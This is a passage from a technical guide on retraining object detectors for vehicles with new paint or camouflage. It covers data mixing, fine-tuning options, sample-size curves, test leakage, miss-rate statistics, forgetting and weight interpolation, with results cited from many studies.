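|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 86.6 |
| 25 | 69.9 | 87.7 | 62.6 | 87.5 |
| 50 | 61.5 | 85.2 | 62.8 | 86.2 |
| 75 | 63.8 | 81.9 | 57.8 | 86.4 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 72.4 | 54.7 | 77.0 |

Pooling all the images would have scored 6 points lower than the 25% mixture on camouflaged vehicles and about 6 points lower on plain ones. Part of the loss at high shares probably comes from flaws in the edits, so a higher share might work with real photographs of the new look. The scores vary by 1 to 6 points between training runs, which may be why 75% looks better than 50% in two of the columns.

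Retraining may work even if only a small share of the training images have the new appearance. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers on tiny photographs with a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), then tested them on impulse noise alone. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. The researchers expect this because networks can often memorise rare examples. But they could add fresh noise to any picture, while an engineer with 100 photographs of striped trucks has to reuse them.

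The number of times each new photograph is repeated is a rough guide to choosing a. A training run of 50,000 rounds with eight images each draws 400,000 images. If there are 100 new photographs, the program uses each one 40 times with a = 0.01 and 1,000 times with a = 0.25. At 1,000 repeats, the detector may memorise the photographs. A larger share makes more sense when there are more distinct photographs.

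Fine-tuning only on the new images is the other extreme, where a is 1 and the loss on the old images has no effect. In the two-feature example, training on repainted trucks alone raises the weight on shape and the constant by equal amounts. By the time the repainted truck scores 0.95, the green shed scores 0.88 and the empty field's score has risen from 0.02 to 0.12. The usual protection is replay, which means continuing to include old images during fine-tuning. Replay also limits forgetting (the loss of abilities the model had before), the subject of *Losing the name before the box* (2026).

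### Four ways to retrain

The same mixture can train a new model or adjust an existing one. The options differ mainly in how many parameters they change.

| Method | What it needs | Training time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch on old and new images | The whole old training set | Longest | Poor results if the merged set is small |
| Fine-tune all parameters | New images, and preferably some old ones | Much shorter | Forgetting, or memorising the new images |
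| Fine-tune a few layers or a low-rank adapter | The same | Often shorter still | The fixed layers may not respond well to the new look |
| Change the prompt of an open-vocabulary detector | A phrase or a few example images | None or very little | A smaller improvement |

Training from scratch gives the engineer full control over the mixture, but it discards everything an existing model has learned, which matters a great deal when images are scarce. In *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a detector trained on only 50 hand-labelled images reached an mAP of about 30 at an IoU of 0.5. A detector of the same type that was first trained on automatically labelled images reached 70.5 with the same 50.

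Fine-tuning all the parameters is the usual choice. The most delicate setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. A detector loses what it learned earlier if the rate is too high and stays too closely fitted to its earlier training images if the rate is too low. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, found the second problem when they trained detectors on street scenes with simulated fog and then fine-tuned them on roughly 800 real foggy photographs. At the default rate, the detectors kept some of what they had learned that was specific to simulated fog, and they did worse than a detector that had never been trained on it. At ten times that rate, they beat that detector by up to 1.2 mAP points. This small gain is uncertain because the comparison used only one random seed, but an engineer who sees no improvement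 from fine-tuning should try other learning rates before collecting more images.

When there are very few images, it helps to keep part of the model fixed at first. In *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026) froze the encoder, the part that turns pixels into features, and unfroze it once progress stalled. This raised the average mAP over six test collections from 30.8 to 33.3 with one example of each class and from 43.1 to 44.6 with five, but with ten it stayed at 47.1. They also found that a model whose parameters all started at random values could hardly learn from so few examples.

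A low-rank adapter leaves all the original parameters fixed and adds a small correction to some of the tables of weights. If W is a table with 1,024 rows and columns, the adapted model uses

W + B × A

where B has 1,024 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 1,024 columns. With r = 32, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 1,048,576, about 6% as many. The engineer can remove the correction later and get the old model back exactly. Stein and colleagues used adapters of this kind, though for their image-editing model and not for the detector.

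Open-vocabulary detectors find objects from a written description, so an operator can try "zebra-striped truck" without further training. The results depend on how common the subject is in the detector's original training data. Yu and colleagues tested one such detector on 100 image collections, including X-rays, circuit boards and aerial photographs. It averaged 15.7 mAP with class names alone and 41.9 after fine-tuning by their method on ten examples of each class. Trucks and stripes are far more common on the web than most of those subjects, so a written prompt should work better for them, but the gap is large enough that fine-tuning is worth testing.

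*Textual Inversion for Efficient Adaptation of Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors Without Forgetting* (2025) describes a method between writing a prompt and fine-tuning. It learns a new "word", a list of numbers that goes into the prompt, while the detector stays the same. In one experiment, the word stood for a setting rather than an object. It was learned from three drone pictures with only the cars labelled, and was meant for finding people and other objects from the air. A word for "striped", learned from a few trucks, might also help with striped buses, but three test pictures are far too few to show how reliable this is.

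### How many images?

Humphreys estimated that retraining on the striped trucks would take thousands of images. Published learning curves, which give a detector's score after training on different numbers of examples, cover training sets from a handful of images to far more.

Yu and colleagues started with a larger version of the detector that Stein and colleagues used. The table gives its mAP on six collections after fine-tuning on 1, 5 or 10 labelled examples of each class. The 0 column gives its mAP with only a written prompt.

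| Test images | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 48.8 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| Insects in close-up | 7.3 | 49.1 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Aerial scenes | 5.3 | 24.6 | 35.3 | 41.5 |
| Fish | 42.0 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 46.3 |
| Underwater organisms | 20.0 | 22.1 | 27.5 | 32.3 |
| Industrial defects | 1.2 | 15.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 |
| Average | 20.8 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 47.9 |

The clip art is closest to the problem of new paint, because it shows common things such as people and cars in an unfamiliar style. The first example of each class brought 63% of the total gain, and the first five brought 98%. After that the curve is almost flat at about 60, so another five examples would probably have changed little. Most of the other collections' curves are less relevant to a repainted truck, because the detector also had to learn unfamiliar classes, which explains the very low starting scores.

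Scores do not always rise quickly at first. In *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026) transferred weed detectors from one field to another and labelled different numbers of images from the new field. Each image is 640 by 640 pixels, and most were cut from larger drone photographs. The scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

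| Original training images | New field | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton field, from a drone | Soybean | 57.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 80.0 | 84.9 |
| Cotton weeds, from the ground | Soybean | 6.0 | 40.9 | 56.8 | 65.4 | 84.9 |
| Another field, from a low drone | Soybean | 4.1 | 37.2 | 49.5 | 62.9 | 75.4 |
| Soybean field, from a drone | Cotton | 7.5 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 35.1 |

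Retraining on 25 labelled images closed 82% of the gap between no retraining and retraining on the full set when the detector moved from cotton to soybean, but only 7% when it moved from soybean to cotton. Weeds in the cotton field were hard to detect, since even a detector trained on all the labelled cotton images reached only 37.4. An engineer who sees no gain after 25 images can't yet conclude that retraining is useless, because a larger set may still help.

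Results also depend on which images are labelled. Prabhakar and colleagues repeated the small experiments with different random selections. With five images, the detector trained on ground-level photographs had a mean score of 41, with a standard deviation of 11 points. With 25 images, the standard deviation was 6 points. A single trial with a few images therefore does not reliably predict the score with a different few.

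Unlabelled images were a weaker substitute for labelled ones. Prabhakar and colleagues tried two methods that adapt a detector to a new field without labels. The first trains it to produce similar features for both fields, and the second trains it on its own predictions. In the move from cotton to soybean, the first method lowered the score from 57.8 to 42.8, and the second lowered it to 50.3. The methods helped in some other cases, but five labelled images gave better results than either in every move to the soybean field.

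Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on much larger sets, from 27,000 to 270,000 street images with simulated fog. Using ten times as many images raised the scores by 19% to 30%. Gains therefore continue far beyond the first few hundred images, but each further point requires many more images. Detectors trained on fog of five different densities did about as well with 75% of the images as detectors trained on a single density did with all of them, so variety could replace some of the volume. The 270,000 images come from only 270 scenes, so many are nearly the same, and adding new scenes might have helped more than adding more frames from the same ones.

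*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) reports fine-tuning a small standard detector, YOLOv8, on images that a larger model had labelled automatically. In direct sunlight on residential streets, mAP rose by 32.73%, the largest improvement in the study. The hardest setting for every model was still unlit highways at night, where darkness, like a complete cover, removes information that retraining can't restore.

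The number of images needed depends on the object and the detector. If a strong general detector already knows the object and its shape is still visible, five to a few dozen varied examples may bring most of the gain. A small detector on a drone, looking at distant trucks, may well need the thousands that Humphreys mentions. These curves measure mAP, not the miss rate at a fixed threshold. Engineers can draw a curve for their own detector by retraining with 25, 50, 100 and 200 images, several times each, and stopping when doubling the number no longer reduces the misses.

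### Confident mistakes after a few examples

A detector trained on a handful of examples may also detect the new object where there is none. Yu and colleagues tested for this by mixing the test images of five collections. A detector fine-tuned on insects, for example, was also run on clip art, aerial scenes, underwater pictures and images of industrial defects, none of which contained its target insects. Every box it drew on those images was a false alarm, and those with high confidence scores lowered its mAP.

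Adding the unrelated images lowered the average mAP by 29% after ordinary fine-tuning on one example of each class, and by 20% after fine-tuning on ten. Yu and colleagues reduced these losses to 23% and 16% by keeping the encoder frozen at first and running several of the detector's last layers side by side, varying their inputs during training and averaging their results. Even with both techniques and ten examples, the score on clip art dropped from 59.6 to 44.3, while the score on insects fell only from 79.2 to 75.7. The test compares fine-tuned detectors with one another, so it does not show how many of the false alarms the original detector would have produced.

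Few road scenes contain clip art, but many contain striped objects such as awnings, barriers and pedestrian crossings. Adding these objects to the training images without a "truck" label has the same effect as the green shed in the two-feature example.

### Does one repair carry over to the next look?

Retraining may remove the detector's error on zebra stripes but leave it just as vulnerable to spots. The classic evidence comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, in which Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of one network, ResNet-50, from scratch to sort pictures into 16 categories. Each copy was trained on pictures with a single kind of distortion, such as blur, low contrast or noise. Each network did much better on its own distortion than people who saw the same kind of picture for a fifth of a second.

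The training seldom helped on other distortions and sometimes made performance worse. The most striking case involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one was close to guessing on the other.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a single network on eight kinds of image at once, and it reached high accuracy on all eight. This supports the mixture argument, since one set of parameters could fit many appearances. But when they left one of the two kinds of noise out of the training, accuracy on it was only 11% to 14%, even though the network had trained on the other kind of noise and several other distortions. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on the omitted noise got more than 70%.

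Later work found that this narrowness has limits. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) showed that training with carefully tuned noise also improved accuracy on many distortions the network had never seen. To explain when this happens, Mintun and colleagues compared 512 combinations of simple image changes and measured how close each came to a test distortion in a network's features. For 12 of 15 distortions, the closer combinations clearly tended to give lower errors. Training on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of a picture helped with motion blur, which looks similar, but changing the colours did not. When they tested well-known training methods on new distortions chosen to look different from the usual ones, much of their benefit disappeared.

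Much larger training collections improved results further. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports that the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy across 17 sets of distorted images. One objection was that these models had already seen blur and noise in training, because both are common in images collected from the web. The six distortions in *LAION-C* were meant to rule this out, and the best models still matched the best human observers on three of them and did far better on the other three. Li and colleagues conclude that these models no longer depend on a single visual cue.

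A small detector fine-tuned for a few kinds of vehicle has less of this breadth. If similarity matters for paint as it does for noise and blur, retraining on black and white stripes should help with green and white stripes, but probably much less with leaves, nets or large spots.

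## Checking what retraining repaired and what it damaged

A retrained detector may find every striped truck in its training images and still miss other striped trucks. It may also have become worse at finding things it used to find. To check for both, an engineer can run the old and the retrained detector on five sets of images, in this order:

1. Striped trucks and roads that appear nowhere in the training images. These show whether the repair works at all.
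2. Trucks with held-out patterns, which are variants of the new look that the engineer kept out of training, such as wider stripes.
3. The old test set, with ordinary trucks and every other class on the detector's list.
4. Things that merely resemble the new look, such as awnings, pedestrian crossings and striped buses. The detector should not label any of them "truck", a mistake that is more likely after training on only a few examples.
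5. Objects outside the class list, if another part of the system relies on the detector to notice them.

If the detector fails the first test, the engineer can go back to retraining without running the others.

Retraining can shift all of a detector's scores, which changes the miss rate at a fixed threshold even if the detector is no better at telling trucks from other things. The engineer should choose each detector's threshold on separate validation images so that both detectors produce false alarms at the same rate, then keep the thresholds fixed for all five tests.

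A detection threshold chosen at one location may not suit another. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained a small standard detector, YOLO11n, to find people in aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. They set its threshold at one location to give 0.5 false alarms per image. At new locations, two runs with the same recipe gave 0.87 and 1.70. The validation images should therefore come from several places, and the test report should include the detector's actual false-alarm rate.

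### Frames from one film in both training and test sets

Data leakage occurs when near-copies of training images, such as frames from the same film, appear in the test set and inflate the score. Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025), in *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*, measured its effect on detectors of rubbish floating down a river near Strasbourg. They first split 6,013 camera images at random into training, validation and test sets. For a second split, they grouped the images by scene, using each image's time and features, and kept each group within one set.

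| | Random division | Scenes kept together |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-n: mAP at an IoU of 0.5 | 93.9 | 48.8 |
| YOLOv8-n: human-made debris missed (%) | 3 | 37 |
| YOLOv11-m: mAP at an IoU of 0.5 | 96.2 | 53.6 |
| YOLOv11-m: human-made debris missed (%) | 1 | 30 |

When the images were divided at random, the smaller detector seemed to miss one piece of debris in 33, but on new scenes it missed more than one in three. Part of the difference may be because the second test set contained more driftwood and other natural debris, which was harder to detect. Grouping images by similarity also makes the test scenes especially unlike the training scenes.

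Published datasets have the same problem. Venkat and Anjali examined HIT-UAV, a collection of thermal drone images, and used the file numbers to infer 39 recordings, all of which had frames in both the training and test sets. Their very small detector found 32.7% of people with the published split and 12.3% when they held out whole recordings. They call this comparison exploratory because they had chosen some settings using frames from the held-out recordings. In one release of the mountain search photographs, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found shared images in every dataset it examined, with up to 10% overlap.

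Separate films can still show the same place. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two large driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, revisit the same locations in training and testing, and that the scores of map-building models drop significantly when researchers separate the locations. For striped trucks, the engineer should separate the images by film, place and individual truck. This is hard with pictures collected online, because several may show the same truck.

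*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes a way to check whether the training and test sets overlap when nobody knows where the images came from. The engineer copies some test images into the training set and retrains. If the sets were separate, the test score should rise sharply, while a rise of less than 5% suggests that they already overlapped. The rule comes from a single driving dataset, and it can wrongly suggest overlap when a detector already scores so highly that it has little room to improve.

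The river experiment gives some support for training on awnings and crossings without trucks when a detector fails the fourth test. Adding images with no objects until they made up 20% of the training set raised the smaller detector's precision from 55% to 70% and cut the share of human-made debris it missed from 37% to 25%, but adding more brought the false alarms back.

### How many test objects

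A detector that finds all the striped trucks in a small test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p and the test objects are independent, the chance of no misses among n objects is

(1 − p)^n

The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The table also gives the limit for tests with a few misses.

| Independent test objects | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (%) |
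|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3 |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If the detector labels none of 100 different awnings as a truck, it may still mislabel up to 3% of awnings.

A hundred frames of one truck provide less evidence than single frames of a hundred different trucks. Suppose 1,000 test frames come from ten films, and the detector either finds the truck throughout a film or misses it throughout. The test then contains only ten independent results. Even with a perfect score, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 frames were independent. Most real films fall between these extremes because their frames are partly correlated.

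When there are some misses, the engineer can estimate the uncertainty by drawing whole films at random, with replacement, and recalculating the miss rate many times. This does not work for a perfect score, because every draw gives a miss rate of zero. In that case, the number of films is the safer value for n. The choice of unit matters even for ordinary photographs. *Losing the name before the box* tested detectors on 21,861 objects in 4,877 photographs. Drawing whole photographs instead of single objects widened one 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6 points, about the width that 9,000 independent objects would give.

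Comparing the two detectors image by image on the old test set helps show how much they differ. Venkat and Anjali did this when they added a second model that rescored YOLO11n's 16 best candidates in each image. The share of people found rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, but the separate 95% intervals, 37.7 to 61.0 and 46.2 to 66.3, overlapped so much that the gain might have looked like chance. Some locations were hard with either set of scores, however, and when they drew the same locations for both, the interval for the gain was 2.4 to 12.5 points.

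### Objects outside the class list

A car has to avoid a fallen tree even if "tree" is not one of its detector's classes. Some systems therefore pass along the regions a detector proposes, whatever name it gives them. *Losing the name before the box*, a September 2026 study from the Korea Electronics Technology Institute, measured how fine-tuning affects these regions.

The researchers started with four detectors that already knew a wide range of everyday objects. They fine-tuned them on small collections of 247 images, of which 185 were for training and 62 for testing. One collection had 22 classes of tabletop objects, another had 22 classes of car parts and damage, and a third had three classes of blood cells. They then ran each detector, before and after fine-tuning, on everyday photographs from COCO. They took its 300 highest-ranked regions in each photograph, ignored the names, and calculated

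coverage = objects that at least one region overlaps with the required IoU / all objects

They counted only objects outside the new class lists. The table gives the loss of coverage in percentage points.

| Detector | Fine-tuned on | Loss at an IoU of 0.5 | Loss at an IoU of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Tabletop objects | 9.96 | 17.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | Car parts | 16.39 | 30.08 |
| OWLv2 | Tabletop objects | 19.96 | 52.24 |
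| RF-DETR | Tabletop objects | 1.29 | 5.12 |
| RF-DETR | Car parts | 5.86 | 12.00 |
| YOLOX | Tabletop objects | 9.74 | 12.87 |
| YOLOX | Car parts | 17.95 | 23.79 |

YOLOX had the largest loss at the stricter threshold, 63.35 points, after fine-tuning on blood cells. All these figures exclude very small objects. Including those objects increased the losses at an IoU of 0.5 in the cases the researchers checked.

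Retraining improved the detectors at their new tasks. OWLv2's mAP on tabletop objects, for example, rose from 63.79 to 79.77. Because OWLv2 takes its class names as text, the researchers could still test it on the old classes. Its average precision on them fell by 87%, from 55.64 to 7.17, while its coverage at an IoU of 0.5 fell by only a fifth, from 97.96 to 78.00. It still proposed a region for most of these objects but no longer reliably named them correctly. The other three detectors lost their old class names when the researchers replaced their output layers, so this comparison covers only one detector and one new task.

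YOLOX still produced many of the lost regions but ranked them too low. When the researchers counted all 8,400 candidate boxes it produces for each image, the loss at an IoU of 0.5 shrank from 10.5 to 0.8 points for tabletop objects and from 17.8 to 2.4 for car parts. At 0.7, between a third and a half of the loss remained because the boxes had moved. Passing on more regions could therefore recover some objects, but the next stage would have more regions to process.

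Fine-tuning treats objects without labels as background, but most of the loss has some other cause. The researchers tested this by leaving out regions that the original detector had scored as likely objects, so that training could no longer push them towards background. This recovered only 4.6% to 15.7% of the loss at an IoU of 0.5. Extending the change to Faster R-CNN's second stage raised the share to between 19.5% and 23.0%.

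### Why the usual test cannot show the loss

The test images for car parts are labeled only for car parts, so if one of them shows a dog, detecting it doesn't raise the detector's score. Two detectors can even give identical outputs on every test image and still differ on photographs of dogs outside the test set. Therefore, no score calculated from the test set, whether mAP or miss rate, can measure how well a detector finds objects outside its class list.

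In the study, two ways of adapting YOLOX reached the same mAP of 18.16 on car parts, but their coverage of other objects at an IoU of 0.7 was 61.13% and 72.50%. Choosing the version with the higher mAP can even be the wrong decision, because among pairs of YOLOX versions with different numbers of trained layers, the one with the higher mAP had the better coverage only 12% to 21% of the time.

The fifth test needs no new labels, because public photo collections such as COCO already have boxes around many kinds of objects. The engineer runs the old and new detectors once each on these photos and compares their coverage.

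### Mixing the old detector back in

The study's repair requires no further training. If θ_old stands for the original detector's numbers and θ_new for the fine-tuned detector's, the repaired detector uses

θ = α × θ_old + (1 − α) × θ_new

Setting α to 0.25 raised coverage for all three detectors on both tasks the researchers tried. It lowered mAP on the new task by at most 2.47 points, and by less than one point in four of the six cases. The published figures imply that, at an IoU of 0.5, YOLOX regained roughly 6 of the 10 points of coverage it had lost on tabletop objects and 10 of the 18 it had lost on car parts.

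Larger shares of the old detector reduced accuracy much more. YOLOX's mAP on tabletop objects was 79.98 with α = 0.25, but 66.61 with 0.5 and 24.18 with 0.75. The best α also depends on how much accuracy the engineer is willing to give up. Limiting the loss to a quarter of a point led to an average α of 0.15, and limiting it to five points led to 0.36.

The mixture has to include the normalisation statistics, which are running averages that the network uses to rescale its features. Ordinary weight interpolation often leaves them out and mixes only the trained parameters. In YOLOX, mixing the statistics accounted for about a third of the recovered coverage after training on car parts and over half after training on tabletop objects. Recalculating them from the new images, a common recommendation, gave 2.2 to 3.5 points less coverage than mixing them.

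Mixing the original detector back in may restore part of the failure on a repainted truck, because the original detector failed on the new paint. The study did not need to consider this drawback. In the two-feature example, the original weights were 3 for shape and 4 for paint, and the repaired weights were 7 and 0. Mixing back a quarter of the original gives 6 and 1, which lowers the repainted truck's score from 0.95 to 0.88. Mixing back half lowers it to 0.73, and three quarters to 0.50. The engineer therefore has to repeat the first test after mixing.

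### When the class list stays the same

The coverage study replaced a broad class list with a narrow one. Adding striped trucks to the existing class "truck" is a milder change, because the training labels can still include all the old classes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found less forgetting when the images changed but the class list stayed fixed than when new classes were added. The losses of 5 to 63 points therefore do not predict the losses from adding striped trucks.

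Detectors can still forget when the list of classes is fixed. In *Orthogonal Knowledge Refreshing for Domain-Incremental Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the same six classes in photographs, then clip art, watercolours and comics, without returning to earlier images. After the last step, ordinary fine-tuning of the feature-extracting layers gave an average mAP of 49.5 across the four styles at an IoU of 0.5, while the researchers' own method reached 65.2. The number of objects the detector found, regardless of class, also fell sharply on the other styles after each round of ordinary fine-tuning, so the detector was getting worse at finding objects as well as at classifying them.

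Their method trains a separate low-rank adapter for each style, keeps the earlier adapters fixed, and adds them all together. Separate adapters alone raised the final average to 60.9. The researchers then limited each training step so that it would interfere less with earlier styles. If g is the proposed change and the columns of M are the directions in feature space that matter most to the earlier adapters, the training program uses

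g − g M Mᵀ

This removes the part of the change that lies along those directions, which raised the average to 64.9. A third addition, which keeps the classes in a similar arrangement across styles, raised it to 65.2.

### Adapters that stay close to their starting values

Further training may weaken an open-vocabulary detector's ability to find objects from written names. Freezing the original parameters and training only adapters does not fully protect this ability, because the adapters also affect searches for objects they were never trained on. *Class-wise LoRA Anchoring for Continual Post-Training of Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tests a way to limit this effect in Grounding DINO.

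They built on DitHub, an earlier method that stores a separate adapter part for each class. When a new task includes a known class, training continues from that class's stored part, while a new class starts from random values. Kim and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from these starting values:

total loss = detection loss + γ × average squared distance from the start

The table gives mAP after training on several tasks in sequence. The classes mostly differ across the 13 tasks, while the six tasks share many classes but show them in different kinds of images. COCO tests general ability. A larger γ keeps the adapters closer to where they started.

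| Detector | COCO after 13 tasks | Average of 13 tasks | COCO after 6 tasks | Average of 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.41 | 46.80 | 47.41 | 53.15 |
| DitHub | 46.85 | 61.72 | 46.26 | 62.49 |
| With the penalty | 48.28 | 62.26 | 46.65 | 61.47 |

After the 13 tasks, the detector with the penalty did better on COCO than the unadapted one. Most of its advantage over DitHub came from the 59 COCO classes that none of the tasks included. On those classes, it gained 0.78 points relative to the unadapted detector, while DitHub lost 0.97. When Kim and colleagues removed the penalty only for new classes, their detector lost 0.95 points instead. They think the random starting values help because these values point in nearly unrelated directions, so the adapters partly cancel each other when the detector averages them.

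The six tasks are closer to the repainted-truck problem, since known classes return with a different look. On these tasks, the penalty preserved slightly more accuracy on COCO but lowered the average task score by a point. For cars, mAP on COCO rose from 48.55 with DitHub to 49.74, but on one of the six tasks it fell from 63.70 to 58.04 because keeping the adapter close to a car's familiar look made it fit the new images less well.

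### Replay, frozen layers and interpolation

The effect of freezing layers, which is commonly advised, depends heavily on the detector. *Losing the name before the box* reports that OWLv2 lost 0.70 points of coverage at an IoU of 0.7 when researchers trained only its output layers, and 52.24 when they trained everything. But RF-DETR lost up to 10.43 points on tabletop objects with some layers frozen and 5.12 with none frozen. Faster R-CNN lost 36.98 points on car parts when the researchers froze its feature-extracting layers and retrained the part that proposes regions, compared with 30.08 when they trained everything. An engineer who wants to freeze layers should train several versions and measure each one.

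Replay addresses forgetting more directly, because mistakes on the old images still raise the loss. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes the old images' loss as a regulariser, a term that keeps the model from fitting the new data too closely. In language models, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replay significantly reduced forgetting. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) lists growing storage and privacy concerns as drawbacks of replay, which is also impossible if nobody is allowed to keep the old images.

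Storing summaries of features instead of images can ease these problems. *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector* (2025) replayed such summaries when adding new classes to a detector, which reduced forgetting. The forgetting occurred mainly in the part of the detector that classifies objects and hardly at all in the part that adjusts boxes.

How well replay works also depends on which images the engineer replays. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, two methods that replay examples from earlier tasks scored 31 to 32 on COCO after the 13 tasks, compared with 47.41 for the unadapted detector. Those examples came from the new tasks, not the detector's original training data, so they could do little to protect its general ability. For a truck detector, replaying images of ordinary trucks protects the old test score, but preserving the detector's ability to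 recognize objects outside the class list probably requires replaying more general photographs as well.

Interpolation needs only a copy of the original detector, so it can be used even when the old images are gone. When some of those images are available, it can be combined with replay. In the coverage study, replay followed by interpolation did better than interpolation alone. A penalty for moving away from the original parameters had less predictable results. At equal accuracy on the new task, it beat interpolation in 22 of 24 comparisons on Faster R-CNN but lost all 24 on YOLOX.

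The engineer should use validation images to choose among these defences and to set α or the share of old images. If the engineer uses the five acceptance tests instead, the chosen detector's scores will be partly due to luck, and measuring its real miss rate will require trucks that weren't in those tests.

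## Training in advance for appearances not yet seen

Retraining repairs a detector only for looks that someone has already used, so new paint can make it fail again until it is retrained. A developer may be able to avoid these repeated failures by training the detector in advance on many invented looks, in the hope that the next real one resembles some of them.

To measure how well this works, the developer can train a detector on k paint patterns and test it on a held-out one. Let M(k) be the miss rate on the held-out pattern at a fixed threshold, M(0) the miss rate without any of this training, and M* the miss rate after training on the held-out pattern itself. The share of the repair achieved in advance is

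T(k) = (M(0) − M(k)) / (M(0) − M*)

Suppose a detector misses 40% of trucks in a new pattern. It misses 25% after training on five other patterns, and 10% after training on the new one. Training on the other five gives 15 of the 30 percentage points gained by training on the new pattern, so T(5) is 50%. At 100%, a new pattern would need no further retraining, and at 0%, every pattern would need its own. Each pattern should be held out in turn, because some are easier than others. The total number of training images should stay the same as k grows, so that the benefit of more patterns can be separated from the benefit of more images.

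### Random textures in a simulator

In a simulator, a developer can vary everything that has no bearing on the correct answer, a method called domain randomisation. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes each image as o(x, e), where x stands for what matters, such as an object's position, and e for what doesn't, such as its texture. Training minimises

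the average over x and e of L(f(o(x, e)), y)

The correct answer y does not depend on e, so this loss favours networks that ignore e, just as retraining on repainted trucks favoured weights of 7 and 0 in the two-feature example. The training images must also show the other objects in unusual paint, as in retraining.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to find the position of a simple object, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. They used crude simulated images and made each one as follows:

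1. Place the object on the table at random, with up to ten other objects.
2. Give the objects, table, floor and robot random textures: a plain colour, a gradient between two colours, or a two-colour checkerboard.
3. Vary the camera and the lights, and add some noise.
4. Record the object's true position as the label.

On real webcam images, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm. Tobin and colleagues kept the number of training examples at 10,000 and varied the number of textures. Accuracy was much worse with fewer than 1,000 textures. This is close to the experiment for T(k), but the lighting varied along with the textures, and the result is an error in centimetres, not a miss rate. Training without other objects on the table raised the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

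Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a car detector in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*. They covered 3D models of 36 cars with textures taken from photographs and scattered randomly textured shapes around them. On real street photographs, the detector's average precision was 69.0 without random textures, 71.5 with 4,000 of them and 73.7 with 8,000. The second 4,000 textures helped almost as much as the first 4,000, so adding more might have raised the score further.

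The cars in those photographs had ordinary paint, so the result shows that random textures can help a detector trained in simulation find normal cars, but not how well they prepare it for repainted ones. Varying the lighting mattered at least as much, since using a fixed light lowered the score to 67.6.

Image-editing models can now vary the surfaces in real photographs. Stein and colleagues added camouflage to their training images, but they tested the detector on the same kinds of camouflage, so their gains don't show whether the training would help with other kinds.

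### Restyled and randomly mixed images

Before such editing models existed, Geirhos and colleagues varied the surfaces in ImageNet images by restyling them with 79,434 paintings. The table shows how training on the restyled images affected a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs and the mAP of a detector that used the network to extract features.

| Training images | Correct first guess (%) | Detector's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 |
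|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Restyled | 60.2 | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Both, then original only | 76.7 | 75.1 |

Training only on restyled images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points, but mixing in the originals recovered nearly all of that loss and improved detection. The network trained only on restyled images also did better than the one trained on ordinary photographs on almost every distortion tested except blur. In the cat-and-elephant test, the share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, although flaws in the test may explain part of that rise.

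Later training can undo the change. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that the network trained on restyled images gave texture answers 79.7% of the time after fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A developer who trains a detector on images with varied surfaces should probably include some of them in every later round of training.

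Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, replaced paintings with random mixtures of simple image changes. From an image x, their program makes

x′ = m × x + (1 − m) × [w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x)]

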